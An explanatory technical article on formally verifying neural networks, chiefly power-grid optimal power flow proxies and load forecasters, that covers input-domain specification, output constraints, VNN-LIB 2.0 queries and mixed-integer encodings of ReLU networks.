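# Formal verification of neural networks and forecasting models against stated constraints and input domains

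## What verification adds to testing on samples

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove a statement about its outputs for every input in a stated set, which is usually infinite. The idea comes from ordinary software. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces it to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Neural networks rarely have a specification as precise as the definition of a factorial, since nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. Proofs about networks therefore tend to concern a narrower property that the outputs should have, such as staying below a physical limit. Electric power systems suit this approach well because engineers already have the limits as equations.

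### The network and its test set

A feed-forward network is a function f that takes a vector of numbers x and returns another vector y = f(x). The calculation passes through layers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the methods, write layer i as

z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i), with z_0 = x.

Training sets the weights in the matrix W_i and the biases in the vector b_i. The activation function σ acts on each entry separately. Much of the verification literature assumes the ReLU (rectified linear unit), σ(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and f is linear within each region. Once training ends, the same input always gives the same output, so "this output never exceeds 100" is a mathematical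 claim that is either true or false.

Developers normally judge a network on a test set, which consists of examples they kept out of training. An introduction for engineers in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) gives the example of a network with 99% accuracy on a test set that leaves out the critical cases. An operator can't tell from that score how the network would perform in those cases, because it measures accuracy only on the samples tested.

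Even thousands of test samples can cover very little of the input domain. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) use several test grids, including a standard one with 99 loads. They let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value and keep 5,000 samples for testing. There are 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29, combinations in which every load is at one of its two extremes. Ten times as many samples would give a more precise estimate of the average error but still leave almost all of these combinations untested.

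Test sets can estimate how the network behaves on typical inputs, which a worst-case proof cannot do. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of learned methods for grid problems, accordingly takes the largest generator violation in each sample and averages these values over the samples. This average is a sensible way to rank methods, but one disastrous sample among thousands barely changes it, and a disastrous input outside the sample has no effect on it.

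### Stating the question

The input domain X is the set of inputs over which someone wants a guarantee, and F is the set of allowed outputs. A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a model's output f(x) is in F for every x in X. For a power grid, X might contain every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal, and F every set of generator outputs within the machines' limits.

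A bare yes or no is often too coarse. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, contrast it with the question of how large the error can get, which is an optimization problem. For a quantity c(x) with limits c_min and c_max, the largest constraint violation over the domain is

ν = max over x in X of max(c(x) − c_max, c_min − c(x), 0).

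If ν is zero, the property holds. If ν is 3 MW, the operator learns how large the violation can be, as well as that the property fails. A 3 MW violation may be tolerable, or a slightly tighter limit during training may remove it. A yes-or-no verifier can also find ν by bisection, checking whether the violation stays below 10 MW, then 5 MW, and so on, although Strong and colleagues object that these calls take a lot of computation and repeat some of the same work.

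A network with two ReLUs is enough to see what can go wrong. Let

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1,

and let the output limit be 0.4. The output rises from 0 to a peak of 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0. A tester who tries x = 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 gets outputs of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and the network passes. The true worst-case violation is 0.1.

### Proved, refuted, unknown

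A verifier can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample, or return "unknown", which in practice includes running out of time. A counterexample is a concrete input in the domain at which the output leaves the allowed set.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes the scoring rules of a competition held every year since 2020. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to prove it, because it can produce the offending input and the organisers can check the claim by running the network once. No check that quick exists for a proof over infinitely many inputs, so its user has to trust the verifier.

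Soundness is important because a sound verifier never declares a false property proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always proves or refutes the property. Definitions of completeness are less consistent than definitions of soundness. Liu and colleagues require that a complete solver never return "unknown" and that every violation it reports be real, while Strong and colleagues mention only the condition on violations. The stronger definition is more useful because the weaker one, taken literally, would count a tool that always answered "unknown" as complete.

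The two-ReLU example also shows why a sound verifier can fail to decide whether a property holds. On the domain from 0 to 1, max(0, x) lies between 0 and 1, and max(0, x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. A quick method that treats the two terms as independent gives an upper bound on f(x) of 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. This bound is correct but loose, because the first term reaches 1 only at x = 1, where the second term is 0.5. The method can therefore prove "f(x) ≤ 1" but must return "unknown" for "f(x) ≤ 0.6", which is also true. Liu and colleagues point out that some solvers report a violation in such cases, so a reported violation does not disprove a property unless it comes with a concrete input that violates it.

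A complete verifier can split the domain at x = 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on. The function is f(x) = x to the left of that point and f(x) = 1 − x to the right, and neither piece exceeds 0.5, so a single split proves that the maximum is exactly 0.5. In a network with hundreds of undecided ReLUs, the number of cases can double with each one. Strong and colleagues cite a proof that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time on the hardest instances. A complete verifier with a time limit can therefore also return "unknown".

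### Bounds from below and from above

Testing a network on an input measures how much, if at all, it violates the constraint there. The largest violation found, however sophisticated the search, is an empirical lower bound on the true worst case. Adversarial attacks, which follow the slope of the output towards bad inputs, usually raise this bound, but as Strong and colleagues stress, they cannot guarantee the absence of failures.

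A relaxation works from the other side. It replaces the network with a simpler set that contains every behaviour of the original and usually some impossible ones besides. The maximum over the larger set cannot be smaller than the maximum over the real network, so

largest sampled violation ≤ ν ≤ bound from the relaxation.

In the example, with the limit at 0.4, the four samples give a lower bound of 0 on the worst case and the quick method gives an upper bound of 0.6. The true value is 0.1, so 0 ≤ 0.1 ≤ 0.6. An attack that starts at x = 0.25 and moves uphill would raise the lower bound to 0.1, and the split at 0.5 reduces the upper bound to 0.1. The worst case is then known exactly, because the two bounds are equal.

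A positive number on the left side proves that the network breaks the constraint, and a zero on the right side proves that it never does. A positive number on the right proves neither, but it limits how large a violation can be. Giraud and colleagues describe their certified bounds in this sense as a safety ceiling. A worst-case guarantee of 0.6 means that no violation exceeds 0.6, but there may be no input with a violation that large.

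### Around one sample or over the whole range

Much of the literature on classifiers deals with local guarantees. The domain is a small neighbourhood of one known input x_ref, for instance all x in which no entry differs from x_ref by more than ε, and the property is that the label stays the same. Such a result can be useful in operation. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) describes an operator who knows that the grid stays safe within ε of some operating point and wants a guarantee that a classifier will return "safe" throughout that neighbourhood.

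A global guarantee covers the whole operating range. Proving a local guarantee at every test sample does not establish a global one. If each proof covers a box spanning a tenth of the range of each of the 99 loads, one box fills 10^−99 of the domain by volume, and 5,000 boxes fill at most 5 × 10^−96 of it.

Extending a guarantee to the whole input domain also requires a different property, because a classifier should not return the same label everywhere. A property such as "Generator 2 stays below its maximum" makes sense at every input and can be stated without knowing the right answer at any of them. A global guarantee requires more computation because, over a wide domain, more ReLUs are on for some inputs and off for others, and a verifier must either split on each of these or accept a looser bound.

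### The grid problem behind most of the examples

A power grid consists of nodes, called buses, and the lines between them. Generators feed power in at some buses and loads draw it out. Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand while keeping every generator within its range and every line within its capacity. Grid operators in the United States solve a closely related problem, economic dispatch, every five minutes (Van Hentenryck, 2025, *Optimization Learning*).

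AC-OPF is the full version. It includes the voltage at every bus, active power, which does the work, and reactive power, which flows back and forth and affects the voltages. The flows depend on products of voltages and on sines and cosines of angle differences, so the problem is nonlinear and non-convex, and solvers can be slow on large grids. DC-OPF is the linear approximation, which fixes every voltage magnitude at its nominal value, assumes that voltage angles at neighbouring buses differ only slightly, and neglects line resistance. These simplifications remove reactive power and make the flow on a line proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. The constraints are now linear, but a solution may be infeasible or needlessly expensive on the real grid.

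Generation also has to match consumption at every moment. A neural network that predicted every generator's output separately would almost always miss the balance by a little. A common solution is to predict the output of all generators but one and let the last, the slack generator, make up the difference. In DC-OPF, its output is the total load minus the output of the others. In AC-OPF, it also covers line losses, and a separate power-flow calculation determines its output. Suppose the load is 300 MW and the neural network sets two generators to 120 and 100 MW. The slack generator must then supply 80 MW. If it can produce only 60 MW, the solution violates its limit by 20 MW, even though both predicted outputs were within their limits.

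### Proxies and forecasters

An optimization proxy is a network that stands in for the solver. Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Informed Active Learning for End-to-End ACOPF Optimization Proxies*, use the term for any machine-learning model that learns to predict optimal AC-OPF solutions. Van Hentenryck reserves it for a network together with a repair step that makes the output feasible, because a plain regression is unlikely to satisfy the constraints. The broader definition is more convenient for verification, since it is the unrepaired network's violations that need a bound. In DC-OPF with linear costs, the cheapest solution lies on the edge of the feasible set, typically with some generator or line exactly at its limit, so even a tiny regression error in the wrong direction violates a constraint.

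In principle, a solver can compute the correct answer for any input to a proxy. One can therefore ask about the worst-case suboptimality as well as the worst-case violation. Suboptimality is how much worse the predicted solution's objective value is than the true optimum.

A forecaster predicts a future value, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, from past ones. Many forecasters are recurrent networks, which apply the same calculation at each time step and pass a state forward. A common type is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which controls this memory with gates. Albarghouthi explains that for an input of known length, one can unroll the loop into a network without loops. The verification question is then the same, with x as the whole window of past values. But the solver has no counterpart here, because past demand does not determine tomorrow's demand, so no calculation from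 the inputs alone yields a right answer to compare with. One can still prove, for example, that the forecast never falls below zero for any window in the domain.

### From image classifiers to power systems

Verification of neural networks developed around the robustness of classifiers, after researchers found that tiny changes to an image could alter its label. Albarghouthi calls robustness the most-studied property, partly because it can be defined without any knowledge of the application beyond a distance between inputs. In 2017 Katz and colleagues verified properties of a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of these properties covers every situation in which the other aircraft is more than 55,947 feet away and much slower, a range of physical conditions that is not centred on a reference sample.

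Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis applied these methods to power systems in 2019, in what they describe as the first such framework to their knowledge. Their networks classify operating points as "safe" or "unsafe". To verify a network, they rewrite it as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They then determine how far one can move from a given operating point before the label changes, and they also prove properties that hold across the entire input space. They mention networks that predict a quantity only as a possible extension. By 2022, IEEE Power & Energy Magazine gave the largest prediction error over a continuous region the same weight as the classification question, using the example of a network that sets two generators for any load between 10 and 300 MW. VeriPhIED, a European research project on machine learning for power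 systems, has the same aim. In CORDIS's *Verified physics-aware machine learning to transform non-linear power system stability and optimization*, a progress report for the period to April 2025, the project team proposes giving operators a provable upper bound on the prediction error instead of a statistical accuracy score.

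## Specifying the input domain and the constraints

A proof about a neural network covers exactly the inputs in the specified domain, so it does not apply to any real operating condition the domain leaves out. If the domain includes impossible conditions, the verifier may report a violation that could never happen. Someone has to write the domain and the constraints as equations and inequalities before a verifier can start, which takes engineering judgement as well as mathematics.

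### Ways to write a domain

Consider a small grid with two loads, d1 and d2, in megawatts. The simplest domain gives each input its own range, for example

60 ≤ d1 ≤ 100 and 60 ≤ d2 ≤ 100.

A box is an input domain in which each input can vary independently within its own range. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) uses one for a test grid with 300 buses, where each load can vary within 25% of its nominal value. A load with a nominal value of 80 MW could then be anywhere from 60 to 100 MW.

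A polytope is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, A x ≤ b, with one row of A and one entry of b for each inequality. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) defines the load domain this way for networks that predict DC-OPF solutions. A box is a polytope with two rows per input. Adding the row d1 + d2 ≤ 190 to the box above cuts off the corner where both loads are close to 100 MW.

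A ball is the neighbourhood of a measured sample x_ref that local guarantees use, with ε as its radius:

‖x − x_ref‖ ≤ ε.

Suppose the measured loads are 80 and 90 MW and ε is 2 MW. If distance means the largest change in any single load, the ball is a square, with the first load between 78 and 82 MW and the second between 88 and 92 MW. If it means straight-line distance, the ball is a disc that leaves out the point (82, 92), which is 2.8 MW from the centre. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define local robustness for numerical outputs as requiring the output to stay within δ of its value at the sample throughout the ball.

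The square ball is also a box. Chevalier and colleagues turn a box of input ranges into a square ball by rescaling each input to run from −1 to 1, for instance by replacing d1 with (d1 − 80)/20. They then put a linear layer in front of the network to undo the rescaling, which lets a verifier designed for small changes to an image accept a whole operating range.

A forecaster's input is a window of past values, and the domain may describe how those values could be wrong. Suppose a meter recorded 50, 52, 55 and 53 MW over four hours. A perturbation set allows the inputs x_t = w_t + e_t, where w_t is the recorded value and e_t is an error. If the only constraint is that each error lies between −1 and 1 MW, the set is a four-dimensional box. An engineer who knows that the meter drifts slowly can add the constraint that the error changes by at most 0.5 MW from one hour to the next. The domain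 then still includes the window (51, 53, 56, 54), which has a constant error of 1 MW, but excludes (51, 51, 56, 52), where the error alternates between +1 and −1 MW.

### Impossible combinations and missing ones

Independent input ranges form a box containing every combination of their values, including many that never occur. Two neighbouring districts have the same weather and evening peak, so their loads usually rise and fall together. But the box includes the point (60, 100), where one district is at its minimum and the other at its maximum. With 99 loads, it includes points where every load departs from its usual correlation with its neighbours.

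This can change the result of a verification. Suppose that under the network's dispatch, the flow on the line between the two districts is (d2 − d1)/2, and the line can carry 15 MW. Over the box, the largest flow is 20 MW, at (60, 100), so the worst-case violation is 5 MW. If the two loads never differ by more than 10 MW in reality, the largest flow is 5 MW, well below the limit.

A box can include realistic cases that random sampling from it would almost never produce, so it is not always too pessimistic, and the samples are not necessarily more realistic. If 99 equally large loads vary independently and uniformly between 60% and 100% of their maximum, their average has a standard deviation of only about 1.2 percentage points around 80%. A random sampler would therefore practically never produce a winter evening when all the loads are near 100%, although such an evening is realistic and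 lies within the box.

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "data manifold" for the inputs that a network will encounter in operation. They argue that specifications should cover only these inputs, since there is no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere. They note that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the data manifold, and that the usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training samples.

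For a power grid, this substitute is risky. Suppose five years of records never show a difference of more than 10 MW between the two districts, and an engineer makes that the limit of the domain. A factory in the first district then shuts down, and d1 drops from 90 to 65 MW while d2 stays at 90. The difference is now 25 MW, so the guarantee no longer applies when the operator most needs it. Small balls around past samples are riskier still, because they also leave out inputs that lie between those of ordinary days.

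The worst-case violation over a domain is at least as large as over any smaller domain it contains. A proof of zero violation over the full box therefore covers the realistic inputs too, without anyone having to decide which ones they are, so it makes sense to try the box first. If the verifier finds a counterexample, an engineer can judge whether it could happen.

If a counterexample could not occur on the grid, the engineer can add a constraint that excludes it and run the verifier again. But repeating this until the network passes risks producing a domain of inputs the network handles well instead of inputs that can occur on the grid. To avoid this, each new constraint should have a reason that would hold for any neural network, such as the size of a grid transformer. Adding constraints to get a pass is tempting because the position of the boundary matters so much. Venzke and colleagues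 find the worst predictions at the edges of the training domain, and Giraud and colleagues see worst-case violations fall when they narrow the load range from both ends.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC (2023) define a domain as the "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". Clearly defined attributes must determine the domain, and the robustness specification should bound them. For global properties, the standard suggests specifying the valid values of each input feature, which is easier when the feature is a meaningful quantity, such as a load or a distance, than when it is a single pixel. The standard also recommends that training data represent the data expected in use.

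The 2022 draft's wording on coverage is stricter than common practice. ISO/IEC (2022) require that a stability criterion, which establishes whether the output stays the same or nearly the same, apply to a whole domain and not to "a specific set of examples" such as the training or validation data. The criterion must also state the input and output ranges it covers. In the published edition, ISO/IEC place coverage of parts of the input domain under verification and validation, and address the domain of operation again under monitoring after deployment. ISO/IEC oblige an engineer to state how large a difference to allow between two districts, but do not specify whether it should be 10 or 25 MW.

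The standard's term "bounded domain" can mislead because it means a domain with a finite number of objects, such as all 8-bit images of a given size. The loads between 60 and 100 MW form a bounded set in ordinary mathematics, but there are infinitely many of them, so they would not be a bounded domain under the standard.

### Linear constraints and what they cost

A few linear inequalities can remove many impossible combinations. In the two-load example, the box covers an area of 40 × 40 = 1,600 square megawatts. The two constraints

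d1 − d2 ≤ 10 and d2 − d1 ≤ 10

cut off a triangle on each side and leave 700. The sum constraint d1 + d2 ≤ 190 removes another 50. It may have a physical reason: if the generators can supply 195 MW and the operator keeps 5 MW in reserve, no dispatch is supposed to serve more than 190 MW. Without such a constraint, the domain could include loads that the generators can't meet at all, where even a perfect solver would violate a limit. When Chevalier and colleagues generate training data for a small grid, they reject load samples for which no acceptable dispatch exists, so their network never sees such inputs in training.

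Ramp constraints do the same for a time window. If demand can change by at most 5 MW in an hour, then |x_{t+1} − x_t| ≤ 5 rules out a window that jumps from 40 to 60 MW and back. Each hourly step needs two inequalities, so the 23 steps in a 24-hour window need 46. Correlations between many loads can need many more inequalities if they are written carelessly. Limiting the difference between every pair of 99 loads takes 9,702 inequalities, while limiting how far each load can be from a common regional level takes only 198 inequalities and one extra variable.

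A mixed-integer solver already works with linear constraints, so these only add rows to the problem, and they can make it easier to solve. Suppose the input to a ReLU is d1 − d2 − 15. Over the box, this ranges from −55 to 25, so the ReLU may be on or off and the solver has to check both cases. If the loads differ by at most 10 MW, the range is −25 to −5 and the ReLU is always off. Venzke and colleagues use the load polytope to tighten the range of every neuron. This requires solving two optimization problems per neuron, one for each end of the range, before the main problem.

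Verifiers based on bound propagation pass ranges or linear bounds through the network layer by layer. A box is a convenient input domain for them because they can maximise a linear function over it by setting each input to whichever end of its range gives the larger value, without searching. This shortcut does not work for a general polytope. Chevalier and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier of this type that runs on graphics processors (GPUs), had no mechanism in 2023 for linear equality or inequality constraints of the kind that power grids need.

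Their solution is to move the constraints into the quantity that the verifier bounds. In the line example, the aim is an upper bound on (d2 − d1)/2 for loads that satisfy d2 − d1 ≤ 10. Choose any number μ ≥ 0 and maximise

(d2 − d1)/2 − μ(d2 − d1 − 10)

over the plain box. At every permitted point the bracket is zero or negative, so subtracting μ times the bracket can't make the expression smaller than the flow. The maximum is therefore a valid upper bound for every choice of μ, and it equals 40·|1/2 − μ| + 10μ. With μ = 0, which ignores the constraint, the bound is 20 MW. With μ = 0.25 it is 12.5 MW, and with μ = 0.5 it is 5 MW, the true maximum. A verifier can improve μ step by step and stop as soon as the bound falls below the line's limit of 15 MW, so in this case μ = 0.25 would already be good enough.

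The method also needs a range for every additional variable, such as the voltage angles. A range that is too narrow excludes real operating points and makes the result inconclusive, while one that is too wide slows the search for good multipliers. Chevalier and colleagues tested the method only on a four-bus grid and a network with four ReLUs, and did not build it into α,β-CROWN. The property was true for all six settings of the line limits they tried, but without splitting into cases the method could prove it only for the two loosest. These tests confirm that the mathematics works, but not that the method is practical on a large grid.

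### Generating the inputs from a few parameters

There is another way to keep unrealistic inputs out, which works even with a verifier that accepts only boxes. One puts a function in front of the network that generates the inputs from a few parameters, and gives each parameter a range. For the two loads, let

d1 = 80 + 15s + r and d2 = 80 + 15s − r,

where s, between −1 and 1, is the common level of demand and r, between −5 and 5, is a local deviation. The loads now differ by at most 10 MW and add up to at most 190 MW, although the verifier sees only two independent ranges. The generated region is almost the same as the polytope above and lacks only a small corner near (60, 60). A linear function always turns a box into a region that is symmetric about its centre, so it can't reproduce the five-sided polytope exactly.

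*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an industrial system, a wildfire detector that works from an aircraft. The project is a collaboration between the Hebrew University and the company Elbit Systems. The detector's network takes two infrared images of the same place, each 25 by 25 pixels, and returns a score for whether a fire has appeared in the newer one. A box over all 1,250 pixel values would consist mostly of noise that no sensor would record.

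The engineers cared about blur. A young fire seen from far away covers less than one pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its signal over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Four numbers determine the patch: the fire's two position coordinates within the pixel, the width of the blur and the fire's intensity. The manufacturer's formula for the blur contains operations that verifiers do not support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to approximate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The property to verify is that the detector's score stays above the alarm threshold for every combination of the four numbers.

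Even with only four inputs and a limit of four hours per query, most queries timed out. Refaeli and colleagues report 548 proofs, 212 counterexamples and 1,251 timeouts. (These add up to 2,011 queries, but their description of the set-up gives 1,698.) The proofs also apply to the imitation of the blur, not to the blur itself. They checked empirically, on held-out samples, that the imitation's error was below the sensor's noise, and they list verification of the blur network as future work.

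### Limits on the output

The simplest output constraint is a fixed limit, such as a generator's minimum and maximum power. Other limits move with the input. Take three buses joined in a triangle by identical lines. A generator with output g, which the neural network sets, is at bus 1, a load d is at bus 2, and the slack generator is at bus 3. In the DC approximation, the flow from bus 1 to bus 3 is (2g − d)/3. If this line can carry 60 MW, then

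g ≤ 90 + d/2.

The generator may produce 105 MW when the load is 30 MW, but 120 MW when the load is 60 MW. Venzke and colleagues compute every line flow by multiplying the net power at each bus by a fixed matrix. They then compare the flow's absolute value with the line's capacity, because the limit holds in both directions. The constraint involves both inputs and outputs but is still linear, so a mixed-integer solver can use it directly. If a verifier accepts constraints only on the outputs, one can extend the network to pass the loads through to its last layer as well.

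Conservation laws are equalities, which a network's separate predictions almost never satisfy exactly. A specification can allow a tolerance, for example by requiring that generation and load differ by no more than 0.5 MW. If a slack generator makes up the difference, the balance always holds in the DC model, and the constraint to check is instead that the slack generator stays within its range. This constraint also involves inputs and outputs together.

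Conservation laws can also describe quantities that the network does not predict. Grid operators usually require the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single line, a requirement called the N-1 criterion. To check a network's dispatch against this criterion, Chevalier and colleagues let the solver choose both the loads and the line that fails. The power balance equations at each bus then determine the flows on the remaining lines. These equations are part of the definition of the violation, and the solver has to satisfy them at every point it considers.

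### Properties that compare two inputs

Some requirements concern the relation between two outputs. For example, a function of one input is monotonic if a larger input never gives a smaller output, that is, f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′ ≥ x. Because a violation involves two outputs, a verifier has to search over pairs of inputs. In general, this requires two copies of the network with the same weights, which doubles the number of inputs and ReLUs.

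Refaeli and colleagues avoid the second copy by fixing one of the two inputs. Their property is that the detector's score should not fall when a fire becomes more intense. They take a real background b without a fire and a fire pattern t, and feed the network the image b + s·t, where the intensity s runs from 1 to 2. They compute the score at s = 1 in advance and then ask whether

f(b + s·t) ≥ f(b + t) for all s between 1 and 2.

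A linear layer in front of the detector produces the image from s, so the query's input is a single number and its limit is a constant.

This is weaker than full monotonicity, which would not allow the score to fall at any point as the fire grows. If the score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.7, the property still holds because 0.7 is above the starting value.

Even so, Refaeli and colleagues found a counterexample for 877 of the 2,011 combinations of background and fire (44%), and proved the property for the other 1,134. Every query finished within five minutes. They don't report how far the score fell, so we can't tell how many of these fires the detector would have missed. A drop from 0.99 to 0.98 is a violation, but it would not matter if the alarm threshold were 0.9. Each proof also covers only one background and one fire pattern, so a new background needs a new query. Forecasters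 have requirements of this type too, such as how a forecast should respond to its most recent input.

### One query for all the limits

A grid may have hundreds of generators and lines, each with its own limits, and a separate query for each of them would repeat much of the same work. Chevalier and colleagues observed that a few additional ReLUs can pick out the worst violation exactly. For any two numbers a and b,

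min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b).

If a is the smaller number, the ReLU returns zero and the result is a. If b is smaller, the ReLU returns a − b and the result is b.

To use this, one first computes the margin of each output, which is its limit minus its value. A negative margin is a violation. Suppose four generators have margins of 12, 5, −3 and 8 MW. The first added layer compares them in pairs:

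min(12, 5) = 12 − max(0, 7) = 5

min(−3, 8) = −3 − max(0, −11) = −3

The next layer compares the two remaining margins, min(5, −3) = 5 − max(0, 8) = −3. The smallest margin is −3 MW, so the largest violation is 3 MW. If the number of margins is odd, one passes to the next layer unchanged. Each comparison eliminates one margin and uses one ReLU, so n limits need n − 1 ReLUs, and the 68 generator limits in Chevalier and colleagues' main experiment need 67. These layers compute the minimum exactly and need no training. The extended network has a single output, and the verifier only has to find its minimum over the domain.

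In that experiment, the original network had 10 layers and 1,000 ReLUs and predicted DC-OPF solutions for the 300-bus grid. Chevalier and colleagues multiplied the generator limits by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and checked each case for violations. α,β-CROWN took about six seconds per case to show that the network violated some limit in the first four, including the one with the real limits. For the loosest limits, it proved in 18 seconds that no violation exists. Gurobi, a general-purpose optimization solver, took 35 to 43 seconds to find the violations and did not finish the proof within an hour.

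The added layers only partly explain this difference. Gurobi solved a mixed-integer formulation on CPUs, while α,β-CROWN used a GPU and a different algorithm, so the experiment doesn't measure how much time the layers alone save. The layers make it possible to give the whole problem to a verifier that expects a neural network with one output.

Combining the limits also loses information, because the result describes only the limit with the smallest margin. If ten generators exceed their limits, the query still returns a single number. A 5 MW violation is small for a 500 MW generator and serious for a 10 MW one, but the minimum treats both the same. Dividing each margin by the generator's capacity before taking the minimum gives the largest violation as a percentage of capacity.

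### Writing the query down

Most verifiers take two files, one with the network and one with the question. The network is usually in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format for trained models. The question is in VNN-LIB, a query language that the annual verification competition uses. Here is a complete question for the two-load grid in words:

*For all loads between 60 and 100 MW that add up to at most 190 MW and differ by at most 10 MW, generator 1 produces at most 80 MW, generator 2 produces at most 60 MW, and the slack generator produces between 0 and 55 MW.*

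VNN-LIB can't express "for all" directly. A query describes a set of conditions, and the solver looks for one input that satisfies all of them. As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, the writer has to negate the property by hand and ask for an input that is in the domain and breaks a limit. In version 2.0 of the language, the file starts with a line that gives the version number and continues as follows:

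```
(declare-network dispatch
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] 60.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 100.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 60.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 100.0))
(assert (<= (+ X[0] X[1]) 190.0))
(assert (<= (- X[0] X[1]) 10.0))
(assert (<= (- X[1] X[0]) 10.0))

(assert (or (> Y[0] 80.0)
            (> Y[1] 60.0)
            (> (- (+ X[0] X[1]) Y[0] Y[1]) 55.0)
            (< (- (+ X[0] X[1]) Y[0] Y[1]) 0.0)))
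```

X holds the two loads and Y the two predicted generator outputs, both indexed from zero. Operators come before their arguments, so (+ X[0] X[1]) is the total load. The last two conditions compute the slack generator's output from the loads and the outputs of the other two generators. If the solver returns "satisfiable", it gives loads that break a limit. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such loads exist, so the property holds.

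The negation is easy to get wrong. If the writer replaced the final assertion with four separate ones, the solver would look for an input that breaks all four limits at once. The slack generator can't be above 55 MW and below 0 MW at the same time, so the query would be unsatisfiable for every network, and the user might mistake this for a proof. The choice between strict and non-strict inequalities matters too. In the wildfire property, the score at s = 1 equals the limit by definition, so a query for a score "less than or equal to" the limit would always return s = 1 as a counterexample.

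With `or`, this query checks several limits at once without additional layers, but it returns only yes or no. The layers that Chevalier and colleagues add output the size of the worst violation, which a verifier can minimise or maximise.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 defines

In the first version of VNN-LIB, a file consisted only of assertions. By convention, variables whose names began with X were inputs and those whose names began with Y were outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies four gaps in the first version. The first version had no formal grammar, and solvers accepted incompatible variants of the language. It could refer to only one network with one input and one output. It did not specify which number type solvers should use. It also did not formally define what a query means, so nobody could prove that a solver answered a query correctly.

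Version 2.0 has a grammar, and each file declares its networks along with the shape and number type of their inputs and outputs. A query can also refer to values inside a network or to several networks. This makes properties that compare two inputs much easier to write. The user declares a second network, states that it is `equal-to` the first, meaning that both are the same model file, and gives its input and output different names. If the first network has input A and output B and the copy has input C and output D, a query that looks for a failure of monotonicity asserts that C[0] ≥ A[0], that any other inputs are equal, and that D[0] < B[0]. Previously, users had to merge the two copies into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that this kept the solver from sharing bounds between the copies, and that the file being verified was no longer the one in use.

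The number type determines which arithmetic the solver's answer should hold for. With `float32`, the answer should hold for a computer's rounded arithmetic. With `real`, as in the example above, the writer lets the solver calculate as if numbers had unlimited precision and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network when it runs on a computer.

Roy and colleagues define the meaning of a query as a yes-or-no question: given these networks, do inputs exist for which every assertion is true? They wrote the definition in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to rule out internal contradictions. But the answer depends on what the network computes, which ONNX does not formally define. Cordeiro and colleagues quote its documentation for the convolution operator, which says only that the operator takes an input and a filter "and computes the output". Version 2.0 therefore lists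 what a model format has to define and leaves the definitions to the format. Until someone formally defines ONNX, the meaning of the network file will remain less precise than that of the query.

Every comparison in VNN-LIB 2.0 is still between single numbers, so a box over 99 loads takes 198 bounds. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, that let a user write "for all" and refer to a whole dataset in a few lines, with software to translate the result into queries for a verifier. VNN-LIB 2.0 also has no way to ask for a maximum, so finding the size of the worst violation requires either bisection or a solver that accepts an objective directly.

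## Exact worst-case constraint violations by mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver maximises a quantity instead of just determining whether a violation exists, so it can return the size of the worst violation and the input that causes it. MILP constraints must be linear, but a ReLU is only piecewise linear, so the method first rewrites each ReLU as a few linear inequalities and one binary variable.

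### One ReLU as four inequalities

Call the ReLU's input v and its output h, so that h = max(0, v). Suppose that over the whole input domain v lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, add a binary variable a and replace the ReLU with

h ≥ 0

h ≥ v

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ v − l·(1 − a).

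Setting a = 0 switches the ReLU off. The third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, which together with the first gives h = 0. The second then requires v ≤ 0. The fourth becomes h ≤ v − l and has no effect, because v is never below l.

Setting a = 1 switches the ReLU on. The fourth inequality becomes h ≤ v, which together with the second gives h = v. The first then requires v ≥ 0. The third becomes h ≤ u, which holds anyway.

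The encoding is exact as long as l and u are valid. If u is too low or l is too high, the inequalities exclude inputs that belong to the domain, and the solver gives no warning.

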